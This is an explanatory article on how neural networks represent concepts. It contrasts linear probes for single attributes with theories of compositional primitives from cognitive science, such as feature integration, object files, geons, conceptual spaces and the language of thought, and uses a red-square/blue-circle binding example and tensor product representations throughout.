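# Single-attribute probing and the search for representational primitives in neural networks

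## What it means to ask how a network holds a concept

Single-attribute probing and the search for representational primitives are two ways of studying how an artificial neural network holds a concept. At each layer, or stage of processing, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each piece of its input. These pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model and image patches in a vision model. In single-attribute probing, researchers test whether a small classifier, called a probe, can predict one property of the input from these vectors, such as whether an image contains something red. In the search for primitives, they look for a small set of reusable parts and the rule by which the network combines them into representations of many different things. The two approaches use the same vectors but can lead to different conclusions about them,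 as a scene with two objects shows.

### A red square and a blue circle

Suppose a vision model condenses each image into one activation vector, and a researcher has trained four probes on these vectors, for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", that are always right. For an image of a red square and a blue circle, all four probes are positive. This doesn't show that the vector records which color belongs to which shape, because all four would also be positive for a blue square and a red circle.

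Whether it does depends on how the model puts the vector together. Suppose the model adds up one fixed vector for each attribute:

h = v(red) + v(square) + v(blue) + v(circle)

For an image with the colours swapped, a blue square and a red circle, the same rule gives v(blue) + v(square) + v(red) + v(circle). The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so the two images produce the same vector. The four probes are still right about both images, since each image contains all four attributes. But no probe, however powerful, can determine from this vector which shape is red, and neither can any later layer that receives no other input.

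The missing record of which properties belong to which object is usually called binding. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses this same pair of images to illustrate a distinction that requires binding.

A code with a separate vector for each kind of object avoids this problem. The first image is then represented as v(red square) + v(blue circle) and the second as v(blue square) + v(red circle). These sums differ if the object vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Under the same condition, a linear probe can still read "red" without error by responding equally to every red object's vector and to no other. Probes can therefore read all four attributes perfectly whether or not the code binds attributes to objects.

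*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) calls a code compositional if objects share the parts that represent their common features, and conjunctive if each combination of features has a distinct representation. The paper compares both kinds of code with the similarities between object representations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. Pairs of objects with one property in common had an intermediate level of similarity, which is what a compositional code would produce.

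Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a measure of binding information in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They describe a scene by two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F has an entry for each property (is there anything red?), and the object code O has an entry for each possible object (is there a red square?). O determines F, but not the reverse. The binding information in a representation Z is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | F), which is how much Z reduces the uncertainty about O once F is known. In the two-object example, with both colourings equally likely, the uncertainty about O given F is one bit, and the plain sum removes none of it.

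They applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a pre-trained vision model, on images of 18 coloured shapes drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes. Linear probes for individual colours and shapes, applied to the model's single summary vector, removed about 70% of the errors that a constant guess would make. Linear probes for whole objects recovered 5.7 bits, but the properties alone accounted for all but 0.3 of these, which is 0.8% of the available binding information. Quadratic probes, which can multiply activations together, found 37.9% in the same vector, and a probe with access to the vectors of all the image patches found 94.1%. A low figure, which on its own looks much like evidence of a plain sum, may therefore reflect the type of probe or where the researcher applied it as much as the model.

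### Features as directions

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for properties in the world, such as fur or a dog's snout, and for things inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction. Here, an attribute is a single property of the input, such as its colour, shape or grammatical number, and a feature is whatever the network represents as one unit. Whether a given network's features correspond to attributes that people have names for is an empirical question.

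The most common assumption about features is geometric. An activation vector with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a point as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once. Different pictures of cats all lie far along the directions for furriness and for pointed ears, so they end up close together. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts in this way, as directions that they add together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the formula for this additive reading:

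h = b + Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ

Here h is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. There may be more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere slightly with one another.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network the formula covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, separated two claims that researchers had conflated. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, which Smith calls atoms, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because the many known features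 that are directions are poor evidence about the features nobody has found yet.

The counterexamples collected since then support this. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, and a recurrent network that stores the position of a token in concentric shells. These cases are evidence against the strong form. The weak form is difficult to refute, since its defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every such claim. One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the choice of feature. In a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for black versus white pieces, but 99% for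 "mine" versus "yours" on the same boards and activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

"Linear" is ambiguous. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the idea that each feature has a one-dimensional direction from the stricter, mathematical idea that features add and scale. A feature that holds the cosine of an angle can satisfy the first and fail the second, because doubling it gives a different cosine, possibly an impossible one, rather than a stronger presence of the same one. The direction that a probe reads along is also not necessarily the direction along which an intervention should push. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* explains this with a change of coordinates. Stretching the activation space also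 stretches the displacement between two activations, but a probe's weights have to shrink to give the same reading.

For the red square, the more important gap is that the formula does not specify what the features are. It gives the plain sum, which loses binding, if the features are attributes, and the conjunctive code, which preserves binding, if there is one feature per kind of object. Both codes satisfy even the strong form of the hypothesis. Smith gives a version of this problem with three colours and three shapes, where a model could use six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. It might learn nine features where the model uses six, simply because its dictionary has room for them.

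A catalogue of features is therefore not yet a list of primitives. A primitive is a reusable part from which a network builds representations of many things by a general rule, so a claim about primitives always covers both the parts and the rule. The six atoms are good candidates for parts. Addition alone is a poor rule for combining them when a scene contains two objects, because it loses track of which parts belong together. Other rules, such as the tensor product, preserve that information and keep the parts reusable.

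### Content, vehicle and format

Philosophers of cognitive science have terms for how the two codes differ. The content of a representation is what it is about, here the colours and shapes in the image. The vehicle is the internal state that carries the content, here a pattern of numbers at a certain layer. The format is how the representation is built and read. A map and a series of sentences can describe the same city in different formats, and the map is better for finding a short cut.

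Comparisons with maps and sentences are of limited use, since nobody inside a network reads its representations. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo instead define a format as the computational profile of a system of vehicles. Two kinds of constraint fix that profile. Inner constraints limit the values that a single vehicle can take, while outer constraints are the limits that one vehicle's value places on the values of others. They compare a format to an action figure, described by which joints move, what positions they can take, and whether moving one leg also moves the other. Together the constraints determine which transformations are available, and hence which tasks the format makes easy.

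They illustrate the value of this with an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Female baboons keep track of a two-tiered hierarchy, with ranks between families and ranks within them, and adjust quickly when it changes. If a baboon stored the hierarchy as something like a list of sentences ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z"), one change of rank would require many separate updates. In something like a tree diagram, moving one individual changes all her relations at once. A tree also helps to explain what baboons cannot do, because a language-like format would be powerful enough for other tasks at which they show no comparable ability. The two hypotheses posit the same content and presumably the same kind of vehicle, neural activity. They differ only in format, and that difference helps to explain both what baboons can do and what they cannot.

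The same test applies to the coloured shapes. In the plain sum, replacing v(red) with v(green) turns something in the scene green, but no operation on the vector recolours the square in particular. In the conjunctive code, replacing v(red square) with v(green square) recolours just the square. But if the object vectors have no parts in common, the network needs a separate replacement for every shape, and learning to recolour squares doesn't help it recolour circles.

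Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a single transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) probably contains several vehicles in several formats, so one answer is unlikely to cover a whole network. Some content sits in directions of the embedding space. Other content sits in the distances between activation vectors. Attention heads, which pass information from one token to another, compute these distances by taking dot products. Some schemes for dividing text into tokens may be purely nominal, meaning that, like arbitrary labels, they have no internal structure that corresponds to anything in what they stand for.

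Mallory argues that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if the network has an operation that exploits it. Attention heads meet this condition for distances between token vectors, since the dot product is such an operation. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one running vector and has no operation for comparing the embeddings of separate words, so the distances between those embeddings represent nothing for it, even if they match relations in the world. Mallory distinguishes the medium, which has every dimension along which it can vary, from the format, which has only the dimensions to which the network's operations are sensitive. The philosopher Corey Maley rejects Mallory's related distinction between analogue and structural representation, but researchers looking for structure can adopt Mallory's condition about operations without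 taking a side on that.

The condition is demanding when applied to the vision model above. The patch vectors of DINOv2-Large contain nearly all the binding information, plausibly because the patch that covers the red square carries both "red" and "square". But this co-occurrence represents that the two belong together only if a later part of the model uses it. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that their probes do not test this. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a linear representation (a linear readout of the feature exists) and its use (changing the representation changes the output accordingly).

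In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) takes a less permissive view of transformers. Klein argues that human language relies on formats more powerful than linear ones, while the transformer architecture supports linear formats at best. From this, Klein concludes that language models are models of their training text, not of human capacities. Because this thesis is about processing, finding that concepts are or are not directions in activation space would not settle it.

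### Two research strategies

Researchers who probe for single attributes choose a property, label a set of inputs for it, and test whether a probe can predict the labels from the activations. They need no theory of the network's code as a whole, and they can repeat the test for any property that someone can label. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give two arguments for using linear probes. First, a network that classifies inputs has to make the classes linearly separable by its final layer, so a linear probe extracts information that the network's own output stage could use. Second, a simple probe has less capacity to learn the task by itself, so its success is better evidence about the activations. The first argument is weaker for earlier layers, where the classes don't have to be linearly separable, and this is one reason why other researchers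 prefer nonlinear probes. According to Davies and Khakzar, probing in its strongest form assumes that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict it consistently. The two-object scene is compatible with that assumption but shows that it concerns only what content the model represents, not the format.

Researchers who look for primitives begin with a hypothesis about parts and the rule that governs them, often one that psychologists or linguists first proposed for people, and test whether the network's activations and behaviour fit it. The argument for borrowing from cognitive science is that its researchers have spent some seventy years drawing conclusions about minds whose workings they could not observe directly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) organises this borrowing around the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: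 the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithms it uses, and their physical realisation. Its example for the middle level again uses coloured shapes. If a system reuses the same parts for several objects and processes the objects all at once, objects that share more properties should interfere more with each other, and the system should sometimes report a red circle when it has seen a red square and a blue circle. Unlike a list of readable attributes, a hypothesis about parts and their rule predicts which mistakes the system will make.

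Another argument for representing colour and shape separately is that eight colours and eight shapes then need only 16 parts, while a conjunctive code needs 64, one for each combination. An engineer might choose a code for that reason, but training may have arrived at a different one. Smith observes that modern deep learning has succeeded largely through models on which nobody imposed a structure for describing the world, and takes this as a reason to doubt that their internals follow a tidy scheme of concepts.

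Smith's other doubt applies to both strategies. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program may look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it may have circuits and heuristics that together produce legal knight moves without any internal state that stands for the rule. The second kind of program has no representation of the rule that a probe could detect or that could be broken down into primitives.

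## Candidate primitives from the study of perception and concepts

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several sets of primitives for human perception and thought, each with its own rule of combination. Most of them were writing about people and did not take the further step of turning their theories into predictions about activation vectors. Those predictions call for different methods. Some theories predict structure that a probe for a single attribute can find. Others predict roles (positions in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence) and fillers (the items that occupy those positions). A single-attribute probe would miss the difference between a role and its filler.

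### Features and attention

Feature integration theory is the theory closest to the problem of the red square. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system first analyses a scene along separate dimensions, such as colour, orientation and direction of movement. The theory's primitives are features, which are single values on these dimensions, such as red or vertical. The visual system registers features automatically and across the whole scene at once. Combining them correctly takes attention, which people direct to one location after another. The features at the attended location then form a single object.

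Their first experiment was a search task. Six people looked for a target among brown Ts and green Xs on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts. In the other it was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. Search times for the green T rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested people checked one letter every 60 milliseconds. For the blue letter or the S, each additional letter added only 3.1 milliseconds on average.

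If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to every object should sometimes join them wrongly. Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, describes an experiment in which people briefly saw two digits and several coloured letters, and had to report the digits first. On about a third of trials they then reported a letter in another letter's colour, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. Similarity between the objects did not affect the errors. People were as likely to give a large triangle the colour of a small outline circle as the colour of another large triangle.

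Location appears to tie features together. In another of Treisman's experiments, people had to say which of two targets was present and where it was. When each target was defined by a single feature (an orange letter or an H), people who put the target in quite the wrong place still identified it on about 70% of trials. When the targets were conjunctions of features (a red X or a blue O), people who got the location wrong were only guessing at the identity. *A world unglued* describes a patient, RM, who was greatly impaired at reporting where things were on a screen and often combined features from different objects.

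A network that worked like this would have separate components for colour and shape, and would record their combination through a shared position. Attribute probes can test for the components but not for the role of position in combining them. The theory also predicts that binding should fail wherever the network merges many positions into one vector. The Psychonomic Society's *It all comes down to objects* argues that this kind of account does not specify which space it means. The early visual system registers positions on the retina, which change with every eye movement, while people perceive objects at positions in the world. This objection has less force for a model that receives one still image than for one that processes video.

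Treisman's work also suggests caution in choosing attributes to probe for. People spot a curved line among straight ones immediately but take longer to find a straight line among curved ones. She concluded that the visual system codes curvature as the presence of a feature and straightness as its absence. A probe that separates straight from curved lines would be equally accurate whether the network had only a curvature feature or a separate feature for straightness as well. Treisman and Gelade also suggested that long practice with one combination of attributes, such as a green T, might produce a single detector for it. By analogy, a network might represent rare combinations using separate features for their parts, and each common combination using a dedicated feature.

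The strict division between fast and slow searches did not last. Ken Nakayama found that people can search quickly for some conjunctions when the features are very easy to tell apart, and Treisman confirmed this. In a 1988 lecture she called her theory too simple and wrong in some respects. Illusory conjunctions are the more useful part of the theory for research on networks, because we would expect these errors from a compositional code but not from a conjunctive one.

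### Object files

Feature integration explains how features are combined into an object at one moment, but objects also move and change. Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that people keep a temporary record, called an object file, of each object they are tracking. The file contains something that picks out the individual object, much like a pointer in a computer program, and entries for the object's properties. The rule of combination is continuity in space and time, so new information from a location goes into the file of whichever object could have reached that location by the time the information appeared.

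In one experiment, two outlined squares appeared and a letter flashed briefly in each. The empty squares then moved to new locations, and a single letter appeared in one of them, which people had to name as quickly as possible. According to Treisman, people were about 30 milliseconds faster if that letter had earlier appeared in the same square than if it had appeared in the other, even though the times and distances were equal. The benefit therefore followed the object rather than its location on the screen.

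Later work suggests that the parts of an object file are separable. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) reviews experiments in which people keep track of an object although they have forgotten its colour or failed to notice that the colour changed. People also forget colour and orientation independently, and they sometimes attribute one object's property to another. The entries in an object file can be quite abstract. A picture of an apple speeds up the response to the word "apple" when the word appears in the same object, but merely associated words, such as "bread" and "butter", show no such benefit.

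If a network has something like object files, its activations should contain a component that stays the same while an object's colour changes, and a colour component that is the same whichever object has it. An accurate probe for "red" provides no evidence of the first component. To find it, a researcher has to vary objects and their properties separately, then check whether each component can change without the other. Some properties may help to identify the object, while others are only stored with it. People usually still see one object when it passes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, but not when it comes out somewhere it could not have reached. *Probing the language of perception*, a conference poster by Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), reports that object files distinguish features that pop out of a display from ancillary ones.

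Psychologists agree on much of this but disagree about the format of object files. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, regards them as iconic, meaning that they represent things the way pictures do. In a picture of a pink square, the same part represents both the colour and the shape, so deleting the shape would also delete the colour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore argue that the independent loss of properties is evidence that object files are more like sentences than pictures. Defenders of the iconic view can point to experiments on apparent motion, in which people see flashing shapes as moving. Which shapes people see as the same object depends on distance and shape together, and the effect of distance is gradual, as one would expect if the representation varied continuously. The independent losses seem to be stronger evidence about how people store properties, because the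 apparent-motion results concern how people match objects from one moment to the next, which may well use a different format.

### Geons and stored views

Colour and orientation are not enough to recognise a cup. To describe the shapes of whole objects, Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed a set of 36 simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Each geon is the volume that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The cross-section has a straight or curved edge, one of three kinds of symmetry, and a size that stays constant, expands, or expands and then contracts. The axis is straight or curved, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations.

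Biederman chose these coarse contrasts because they stay the same from almost any viewpoint. A straight edge still looks straight when an object turns, for example, while the ratio of the object's apparent length to its width changes. Biederman and Bar (1999) call straightness a nonaccidental property and the length-to-width ratio a metric property. The rule of combination specifies the geons' relative sizes, their orientations and where they join. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle on top makes a pail. Biederman compares geons with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. English needs only about 44 of them, and their order distinguishes "rough" from "fur".

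The best-known test used line drawings with parts of the outline removed. In one set, Biederman left gaps where the eye could continue the line smoothly, so the volumes and the connections between them were still recoverable. In the other set, the gaps were at the corners and joints where one volume meets the next. Macmillan's textbook figure *Support for Biederman’s recognition-by-components theory* shows that people recognised the objects in the first set but not those in the second. The amount of missing outline could not explain the difference, because people could still recognise objects in the first set when as much or more of the outline was gone. The experiment is good evidence that some contours matter much more than others, although it does not show that people match them to a list of 36 shapes.

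According to view-based theories, people store objects as they looked from particular viewpoints and compare new views with these. Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman tested this in 1992 with unfamiliar objects that resembled bent paper clips. Participants learned each object from two ranges of viewpoints. They then made the fewest errors on new views between those ranges, more on views beyond them, and the most on views from a perpendicular direction. The direction should not have mattered if they had extracted a description that was the same from every angle. Biederman replied that bent wires differ from each other only in metric properties, so his theory did not predict that people would recognise them equally well from all sides.

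Both sides may be right about different objects. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the visual system uses stored views as well as descriptions of parts, and they cite evidence for part descriptions that does not depend on rotation. People judge two unfamiliar objects with the same arrangement of parts to be more alike than two that are geometrically closer but have different arrangements. If a vision model uses geons, a probe that detects cylinders in cups should also work for pails and from new viewpoints, and the activations should change more when an edge goes from straight to curved than when the object rotates. If the model stores views, activations should change gradually with rotation, and a probe for a part should work best for the objects and viewpoints it was trained on.

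### Core knowledge

Developmental psychologists have looked for primitives in what infants understand before they can speak. Elizabeth Spelke, and Carey in a related account, argue that infants have separate systems for a few domains, including objects, number, space and agents. The primitives are whole categories, such as "object" or "agent", with principles that govern them. For example, objects hold together as they move and travel along unbroken paths. These principles determine how representations combine within a domain. Spelke has proposed that children learn to combine representations from different domains mainly through language.

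In 1996, Fei Xu and Carey tested how infants work out how many objects are present. Infants watched a toy come out from one side of a screen and go back, and then a different toy do the same on the other side. The experimenters lowered the screen to reveal either one toy or two and measured how long the infants looked. Infants tend to look longer at something unexpected, so those who had inferred two toys should have looked longer when they saw only one. Ten-month-olds did so only if they had first seen the toys side by side, while twelve-month-olds could infer two toys from the difference between them. Younger infants therefore seem to rely on location and movement to decide how many objects there are, much as the theory of object files would predict.

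Researchers disagree about whether core knowledge is innate. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) reports that many think it is, based on brain imaging in children and the presence of these abilities in very remote cultures, while others think infants learn them early. The answer matters less for probing than for training, because a network could learn the category "object" from data and still hold it as a reusable part. Luo and colleagues argue that language models lack core knowledge, but their evidence comes from the behaviour of earlier models such as GPT-4o.

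The theory allows different formats for different domains. For objects, it predicts a component that persists while the object is hidden and doesn't depend on the object's appearance. For larger numbers, Carey and others describe an analogue magnitude, a mental quantity that grows with the number it represents, so two numbers are easier to tell apart when the ratio between them is larger. In a network, this would be a direction or curve along which activations move as the number of items grows, with more overlap between the activations for 9 and 10 than between those for 9 and 18. A probe that predicts number is a natural first test for such a code, provided it also works for new kinds of items.

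### Concepts as regions

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors presents the theory of concepts closest to attribute probing. Its primitives are quality dimensions, such as hue, brightness, pitch and weight. Dimensions that people cannot separate, such as the hue and brightness of a colour, form a domain. A property such as "red" is a region of a domain, and a concept such as "apple" is a set of regions in several domains (colour, shape, taste), with weights for how much each domain matters. Combining "green" with "apple" replaces the apple's usual colour region with the region for green.

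Gärdenfors adds that natural properties are convex regions. This means that if two points x and y are in the region, so is every point between them:

tx + (1 − t)y, for every t from 0 to 1

The category "red" is convex if every shade between two red shades is also red. In 2010, the linguist Gerhard Jäger tested whether colour categories are convex, using the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages had named 330 colour samples. He placed the samples in a space where distance approximates how different two colours look, used a statistical method to reduce variation between speakers, and found that each language's categories were close to convex. This result covers only colour, for which a good map of the space already existed. Convexity is much harder to test for concepts like "furniture".

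The theory has a simple mathematical connection with linear probes. Suppose each property has a prototype p, a typical example, and a point x belongs to the property with the nearest prototype. The squared distance between them is

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² − 2p·x + ‖p‖²

The first term, ‖x‖², is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of p·x − ½‖p‖². This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes for each class. If a network's activations formed a conceptual space of this kind, linear probes for its properties would succeed.

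A successful probe does not show that the theory is right, because a probe needs only a boundary, while the theory also concerns distances and the points in between. To test those, researchers would have to compare distances between activations with people's similarity judgments, or check whether the network still treats the average of two "red" activations as red. A dimension may also need more than one direction in activation space. Hue, for example, is circular, so it needs at least two.

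Unlike object files, conceptual spaces do not by themselves explain how objects are kept separate. A red square is a point in the combined space of colour and shape, and a scene with two objects has two points. The theory explains how these points relate, but it gives no rule for how a single vector could represent both and keep them distinct.

### The language of thought

According to the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended in 1975, people think in a system of symbols that combine like the words of a language. The system need not resemble any natural language. Its primitives are symbols for individual things, properties, relations and logical operations, and a syntax combines them into complex representations. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues break the hypothesis down into six properties. They predict that these properties tend to occur together, though a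 representation may have only some of them. The following table lists each property with a sign of it that a researcher could look for in a network.

| Property | What it requires | Possible sign in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | An object and each of its properties have separate symbols | Removing "square" leaves "pink" intact |
| Role-filler independence | A role is the same whatever fills it, and a filler is the same in every role | A decoder for "John" as the one who loves also works for "John" as the one loved |
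| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate applies to an argument, and the result is true or false | The code distinguishes "that red object is round" from "that round object is red" |
| Logical operators | NOT, AND, OR and IF are symbols too | One component for negation works with any statement |
| Inferential promiscuity | Inferences can use the representation automatically, without natural language | Later layers use the same code in many kinds of inference |
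| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without sensory detail | A picture of a bottle and the word "bottle" share a component |

One of their main pieces of evidence is a 2016 study by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, who taught people invented words from examples. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers then built several computer models that learned the same words with different sets of primitives, and compared the models' guesses with people's. Models that had only simple features, or that judged new objects by their similarity to earlier examples, matched people's guesses poorly. Models that had a single logical operation and built the others from it did better, and models that had the usual set (and, or, not, if) did better still. The best models also had quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

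A model can predict people's answers without working the way they do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that more evidence is needed, but argue that some experiments also measure the process. When people memorised geometric shapes, the length of a shape's description in a proposed language of geometry predicted how long they took to memorise it and later recognise it. This is better evidence than a match in answers alone, although complicated shapes might also take longer to process in other codes.

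Other critics point to deep learning. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2015 that the success of neural networks in translation raises serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires symbolic expressions and rules of inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that a network can match human performance by other means, and they list tasks on which the networks of the time failed. For example, DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, could not reliably distinguish a spoon in a cup from a cup on a spoon. Such failures only weakly support the hypothesis, since later models may not share them, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make no claim about what networks can do in principle. More importantly, they answer that networks might themselves implement a language of thought. Finding out whether a given network does so requires examining its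 activations, because success at translation is compatible with either answer.

Single-attribute probes can partly test some of the six properties. For example, training a probe on pictures of bottles and testing it on the word "bottle" partly tests for abstract content. But role-filler independence and predicate-argument structure concern how the parts fit together, so testing them requires including the same items in different roles. A study of human vision by Alon Hafri and colleagues is a good example of such a design. They asked people to look for a picture of one relation, such as a phone in a cup, among many other pictures. People mistakenly responded more often to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. Neither picture shared any objects with the target, so the relation "in" must have had an effect of its own.

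### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn applied the hypothesis to neural networks in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They began with a regularity they called systematicity, which is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A language of thought explains this because both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in the same structure, so a mind that can build one can build the other. By contrast, a network with a separate unit for each whole thought could have one unit without the other. It could be wired or trained to have both, but its architecture would not require it to.

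Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that networks can behave systematically, but they present a dilemma about why. If a network's representations have no constituents, its systematicity is an accident. If they do have constituents, and the network's operations depend on them, then the network implements a classical symbol system, and the symbols still explain the systematicity. The argument leads to the prediction that the activation vectors for the two sentences should have the same parts for John, Mary and loving, and should differ only in who has which role. A plain sum of three word vectors fails this test, as a sum did for the coloured shapes.

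The philosopher Elisabeth Camp replies that maps are also systematic, at least to some degree, since anyone who can draw a church north of a river can draw one south of it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept the point and no longer treat systematicity as enough to establish a language of thought, which is one reason for their longer list. On their view, a network that handles every new combination correctly could still have a format unlike a language.

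In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a different reply, which rejects the dilemma itself. He described a way to bind each filler to its role by multiplying their vectors and then adding the results, which lets a network represent structure without storing separate symbols side by side. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that these tensor products only simulate the combination of symbols, because the original elements do not keep their identity in the result, and so role-filler independence is lost. Yet under suitable conditions the network can recover each filler exactly with a further multiplication. The disagreement is therefore about whether a part must be present in the vector itself, or whether it is enough that the network can always recover it.

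## How parts could be combined in one vector

Smolensky's multiplication is one of several ways to combine parts without losing their arrangement. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the proposals, some of them decades old, and sorts most into three classes. A network could transform each part with its own matrix, multiply the parts' vectors together, or leave the parts in separate tokens and link them by reference. Each avoids the limits of addition, which, in the survey's example, cannot record whether a duck is sitting on a capybara or the reverse.

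### A separate matrix for each role

Let x be the vector for the animal on top and y the vector for the animal underneath. With two different fixed matrices, A and B, a network can store the ordered pair as

r = Ax + By

If the animals trade places, the result is Ay + Bx, which is almost always a different vector. To check whether the animal on top has a feature with direction v, a later layer can take the dot product of r with Av. For the animal underneath, it uses Bv. This works approximately if the feature directions are nearly at right angles and A and B are random rotations, because in a space with many dimensions the rotated directions will also be nearly at right angles. This increases interference, since the same space has to hold twice as many directions. Longer lists need even more directions, which limits how many features the network can have.

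Each matrix works like a slot where the network writes data for later use. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention heads do something similar when they take information from one token, multiply it by a matrix and add the result to another token's vector. The match isn't exact, because the matrices in a real attention head usually discard some information, and different heads aren't guaranteed to write in clearly different directions.

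A network could store a tree with two matrices by computing each parent's vector as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its left and right children. In the root's vector, the right child of the left child is then multiplied by M₁M₂, and the left child of the right child by M₂M₁. These products generally differ, so each position in the tree has its own transformation.

Separate matrices only help if the roles are the right ones. For the coloured shapes, it might seem natural to use A for colours and B for shapes. A red square and a blue circle then add up to

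A(v(red) + v(blue)) + B(v(square) + v(circle))

and so do a blue square and a red circle. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes the same failure with pairs of letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", storing ab and cd together gives the same result as storing ad and cb.

One solution is to give each object a slot, so that the scene becomes A(v(red) + v(square)) + B(v(blue) + v(circle)). Swapping the colours now changes the vector by (A − B)(v(blue) − v(red)), which is zero only if the maps A and B send the difference between the colours to the same vector. But the network then needs a rule for assigning objects to slots, such as by their position in the image. The other solution, which Smolensky discusses for letters, is to bind the parts directly to each other. The letter a takes the role "followed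 by b", and similarly red can take the role "colour of the square".

### The tensor product

In a tensor product representation, every filler and every role has a vector of its own. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses fractions as an example, with one vector for the number 3 and another for the role of numerator. The network binds a filler f to a role r with the outer product frᵀ, a matrix that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. It then adds up the matrices for all the pairs:

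T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … = Σᵢ fᵢrᵢᵀ

For the coloured shapes, the colours can be the fillers and the shapes the roles, with red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). Red and square can use the same numbers because colours always correspond to the rows of the matrix and shapes to the columns. The outer product for a red square has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the one for a blue circle has its 1 in the bottom right. Their sum is the identity matrix. In the swapped scene, which has a blue square and a red circle, the ones are off the diagonal.

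| | Red square and blue circle: square | Red square and blue circle: circle | Blue square and red circle: square | Blue square and red circle: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find out what colour the square is, the network has to undo the binding. Smolensky proved that it can do this without error if each role has only one filler and the vectors for the roles in use are linearly independent. For every role vector rⱼ there is then an unbinding vector uⱼ, whose dot product is 1 with rⱼ and 0 with every other role vector in use. Multiplying T by uⱼ removes all the fillers except the right one:

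Tuⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ(rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

In the example above, the role vectors are at right angles and have length 1, so each is its own unbinding vector. Multiplying the first matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which is red, while multiplying the swapped matrix by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is blue.

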